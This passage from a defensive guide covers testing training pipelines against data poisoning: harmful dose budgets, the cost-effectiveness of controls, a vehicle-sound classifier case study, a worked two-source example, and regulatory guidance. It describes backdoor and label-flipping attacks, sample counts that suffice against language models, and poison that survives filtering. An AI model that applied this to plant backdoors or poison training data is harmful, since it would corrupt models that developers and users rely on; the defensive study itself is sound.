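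To find the harmful budget, the developer defines harm, for instance as an attack success rate above 5%, and then tests several doses with several seeds each. If 200 poisoned samples never cause harm and 300 do, the budget lies between the two, and a cautious developer would use 200 as the threshold. With language models, the developer should apply the same number of samples to the full model rather than the same share of the data, because Souly and colleagues found that the number needed hardly changed with scale. If 200 samples do no harm in a proxy trained on a tenth of the data, the same share would be 2,000 samples in the full model, which could be harmful.

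A test can also overestimate the harmful budget if the full model is more vulnerable than the proxy, as with Hu and colleagues' agents, so it is worth testing proxies of two or three sizes. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that tests can also drastically underestimate a model's vulnerability when they select poisoned samples at random or by simple rules. On one small benchmark, the paper puts a successful optimised attack at about 76 GPU-hours, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars in rented hardware.

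If the attacker wants to change the model's output on particular inputs, the average success rate can mislead too. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that an average over randomly chosen targets mixes easy and hard ones, and proposes judging attacks by the hardest. That makes sense for comparing attacks, but a developer setting a budget should also look at the easiest targets, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those.

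In step 5, the developer should test controls separately and together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds generated text to crawlers, through a public filtering pipeline. The language check removed 93.9% of it and the Gopher rules removed the rest, so none of it reached the final quality classifier, which would have accepted 89.7% of it. A developer who saw only the combined result might remove the language check to collect more languages, expecting the classifier to catch the nonsense.

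For step 6, let *a* be the probability that someone attempts an attack, *s* the probability that it succeeds and *D* the damage. A control that lowers *s* from *s*₀ to *s*₁ saves, on average,

*a* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × *D*.

Nobody knows *a*, but it cancels out when the developer compares two controls against the same attack. Suppose a second reviewer costs 5,000 euros and lowers the attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, while a scanner costs 2,000 euros and lowers it to 60%. Per 1,000 euros, the reviewer lowers the rate by 16 percentage points and the scanner by 15, but with the scanner alone the attack would still usually succeed. Choosing between protecting web text and protecting contractor data is harder, because the attackers differ and the developer has to guess how likely each is to attack.

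Any loss of model quality should count against a defence. According to *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), defences against poisoning usually reduce an attack's effect without removing it completely, and make the model less accurate.

### Trucks that a classifier mistakes for cars

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) applied parts of such an analysis to a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The model was a small neural network that classified spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Dahme used about 9,600 recordings from road intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of them and trucks 2.7%, or about 260 recordings.

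The simulated attacker wanted the model to classify trucks as cars. In the label-flipping attack, Dahme relabelled some of the truck recordings as cars. In the backdoor attack, he also added a white square to the corner of their spectrograms as a trigger.

| Attack | Trucks relabelled | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.6% | About 0% |
| Label flipping | 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
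| Label flipping | 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| Label flipping | 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| Backdoor, tested without the square | 48 | 87.44% | 94.87% |
| Backdoor, tested with the square | 48 | 87.44% | 94.87% |

The label-flipping results are averages over three seeds. The smallest dose, 48 flipped labels, was 0.5% of all recordings but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set, which helps explain why so few changes had such a large effect. Because the experiment tested no smaller dose, it showed only that the number of flips needed to cause harm is at most 48.

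Overall accuracy hardly changed because trucks are rare. If trucks make up a share *β* of the test set and their accuracy falls from *r*₀ to *r*₁, while the results for other vehicles stay the same, overall accuracy falls by

*β* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁),

which can't exceed *β*. With *β* = 2.7%, the model could misclassify every truck and lose at most 2.7 percentage points. Dahme says that so small a drop would disappear in the ordinary variation between training runs. That depends on the model, and a developer can check it by training several clean baselines.

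Some of the numbers are inconsistent, though. Dahme reports 192 relabelled trucks, but the training set had only about 182. The clean baseline is also doubtful. If the clean model had classified nearly all trucks correctly, a poisoned model that misclassified 95% of them would have been about 2.6 points less accurate. Yet with 48 relabelled trucks, the reported accuracy didn't fall at all. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks, or the poisoned models happened to do better on other vehicles. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so 87.6% is compatible with poor results on trucks. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 95.7% comes from the poison.

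Dahme also rated how exposed each stage of the pipeline is to the two attacks:

| Stage | Label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sound files | Low | High |
| Label files | High | Low |
| List of processed files | High | High |
| Creation of spectrograms | Low | High |
| Assignment to training, validation and test sets | High | Medium |
| Saved model | Not applicable | High |

These ratings are his judgement, since he didn't attack the stages separately. At least one, the rating for raw sound files, seems too high for the backdoor he tested. Planting that backdoor required changing labels as well as spectrograms, so someone who could edit only the sound files couldn't have done it. The assignment of recordings to the training and test sets deserves attention, because someone who controls it could also leave the affected trucks out of the test.

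His table of controls mixes one measured result with judgements:

| Control | Catches label flipping | Catches the backdoor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No | Measured |
| Separate scores for each class | Yes | No | Judgement |
| Hashes of label files | Yes | Partly | Judgement |
| Hashes of spectrogram files | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
| Signed files at every stage | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
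| Automatic search for unusual features | Partly | Yes | Judgement |
| People inspecting spectrograms | Partly | Yes | Judgement |

Separate class scores would have revealed this backdoor, contrary to the claim that they miss it, because the backdoored model misclassified 94.87% of trucks even without the trigger square. Too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the model to recognise trucks at all, and the trigger made no difference. Class scores would miss a backdoor that affected only trucks with the square. Hashes of the spectrogram files couldn't have caught the label flipping, because that attack left the spectrograms unchanged.

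Dahme recommends combining the hashes of all records, including their labels, into one signed value and checking it before training. The program he wrote to do this rejected a poisoned list. The check protects the labels from changes made after signing. But his threat model also includes a dishonest labelling company, and if that company delivered wrong labels, the developer would sign them.

### An invented example with two sources

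Suppose a team trains a model on web text and on examples from a contractor. Its proxy tests showed no harm from up to 200 poisoned samples of either kind, although the real thresholds would probably differ between the two sources. The team assumes that a stranger can make 200,000 attempts to plant a comment, each with Graf and colleagues' 0.13% chance of inclusion. The contractor delivers 500 examples and could poison all of them. The team discards 10% of delivered examples for ordinary reasons, and the other 90% reach the training set.

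| Case | Attempts | Inclusion probability | Expected poisoned samples | Threshold of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, present filters | 200,000 | 0.13% | 260 | Exceeded |
| Web text, filters that halve inclusion | 200,000 | 0.065% | 130 | Not exceeded |
| The same filters, twice as many attempts | 400,000 | 0.065% | 260 | Exceeded |
| Contractor, no review | 500 | 90% | 450 | Exceeded |
| Contractor, review removes 80% of poison | 500 | 18% | 90 | Not exceeded |

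The expected amount of poison is the number of attempts multiplied by the inclusion probability, so halving either has the same effect. But the attacker can make up for a better filter by trying more often. If the filter halves the inclusion probability, the attempts needed to reach 200 poisoned samples rise from about 154,000 to about 308,000, which may only mean running an automated tool for twice as long.

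The contractor can't make up for the review in this way, because reaching 200 samples would now take more than 1,100 poisoned examples and the contract covers only 500. The review could perform considerably worse than expected and still be enough, since it has to remove only 56% of the poison to keep the total at 200. Without a limit on deliveries, the contractor could defeat the same review by sending more data.

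A developer can't stop strangers from posting comments, but it can limit what it accepts into its training data. Capping the number of documents from any one website works against someone who buys a domain and fills it with poisoned documents, but does little against comments scattered over thousands of sites. The developer could remove comment sections altogether to keep those out, but it would also lose genuine conversations.

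The team should also leave a margin below the threshold, because the number of samples that get through varies by chance. If the expected number is 180 and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, 200 or more get through about one time in 13. The variation is larger if one lucky choice of website lets in many samples together.

### What different controls stop

| Control | What it stops or repairs | What gets past it |
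|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Nothing directly, but they show which other data came from a bad source | Poison that nobody has noticed |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes after someone has hashed or signed the data | Poison already present, or an insider who can sign |
| Source limits | One party supplying enough poison on its own | An attacker spread over many sources |
| Human review | Visible errors, such as wrong labels | Correctly labelled poison, or small doses when reviewers read only a sample |
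| Automatic filtering | Unusual or familiar kinds of poison | Poison designed around the filter |
| Retraining from a trusted snapshot | Damage from poison added after the snapshot | Poison already in the snapshot |

Hashes and signatures are cheap for data that should never change, but less suitable for web pages, which change constantly for harmless reasons.

Retraining from a snapshot helps only after someone has discovered an attack. The developer has to know roughly when the poison arrived, which requires provenance records, and must close the entry point before collecting new data. Retraining might take an afternoon for a small classifier, but it could mean repeating much of pretraining for a large language model.

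Filters need the most sceptical testing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 158 documents from Poison Fountain and found defects in 69.6% of them. The filters used to build FineWeb kept 27, of which 23 (85%) were defective. The higher rate could be due to chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that the filters removed defective documents more often than sound ones.

Some poison may be impossible to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no obvious sign of it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Paraphrasing removed nearly all the gibberish triggers in Graf and colleagues' test, so a control that works very well against one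 kind of poison can fail against another. Draganov, Dur and colleagues suggest also examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

The security organisation OWASP, the EU AI Act, and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners all call for protecting training data, but none of them requires simulated poisoning.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists ten preventive measures for language models, including tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers and keeping earlier versions of datasets. It also suggests storing information from users in a separate database, so that developers can correct it without retraining the model. The measure closest to simulation is to test robustness "with red team campaigns and adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". The example is confusing because federated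 learning is a way to train a model, not an adversarial technique. OWASP also recommends monitoring the training loss to detect poisoning. This may catch crude attacks, but Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can design poisoned data with low loss.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) on 22 May 2025. Agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, mainly for organisations that use AI systems. The document, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), advises organisations to:

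- keep a signed record of data changes that nobody can rewrite unnoticed;
- have whoever revises a dataset sign the revision;
- check the training database's certificate before each run, and stop the run if the check fails;
- ask suppliers of data and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data.

For web data, it suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, though the developer would also lose pictures that appear on only one.

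The guidance mentions adversarial testing "when appropriate and possible" in a table of life-cycle stages, but its measures against poisoning don't include simulating an attack. It does say that data curators and model providers should ideally have evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works. Simulated poisoning would be a natural way to get that evidence.

Two parts of the guidance need correcting. The first is the warning that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. As explained earlier, that figure is better read as the chance that a malicious edit reaches a snapshot. The second is the advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues found, in experiments published later in 2025, that adding clean data gave little or no protection against backdoors in language models.

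The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties on poisoning apply only to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires providers to manage data appropriately, including where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning.

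Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider could include a limit on how often an attack succeeds at a stated dose of poison, but the article doesn't mention poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses Article 15 alongside Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. If someone builds such a model into a high-risk system, the duties for the model still apply alongside those for the system.

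In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed Articles 10 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15 or of the parts of Article 10 on data origin and errors.

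The recitals in the pre-adoption text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say that late technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. One draft cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers data and model poisoning. Its published scope largely repeats Article 15(5), so it doesn't indicate whether providers will have to simulate attacks.

### Test tools

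Developers can use ready-made attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that IBM started and later transferred to the Linux Foundation. Its poisoning attacks include backdoors and clean-label attacks on image classifiers, and it also has defences designed to detect poisoned samples. A developer can use ART to poison a copy of a dataset, retrain a model and compare the result with a clean baseline. Many of the poisoning attacks target classifiers, so testing language-model pretraining would need additional code.

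Dioptra, an open-source testbed from NIST, helps organise such experiments. Users combine models, datasets, attacks and defences into a test, run it with different settings and keep a record that lets others repeat it. This helps with steps 4 and 5, where a developer may need dozens of runs that differ in only one setting. Neither tool can supply a realistic inclusion probability on its own, because that depends on the developer's crawlers, filters and suppliers.

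### Cases in which testing changed a pipeline

The clearest documented case is still the work of Carlini and colleagues, which led several dataset maintainers to publish hashes. The joint guidance also repeats their price estimates and recommends their countermeasures. But those changes came from measuring how easily an attacker could replace data, not from finding how much poisoned data causes harm and then retraining with each control switched on.

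No company in the experiments and surveys described so far carried out the whole procedure on its own pipeline and published what it changed. Companies have little reason to publish such results, since a useful account would reveal where the pipeline had been weak. Developers therefore can't look up how much a control has reduced poisoning elsewhere and have to measure its effect on their own data.
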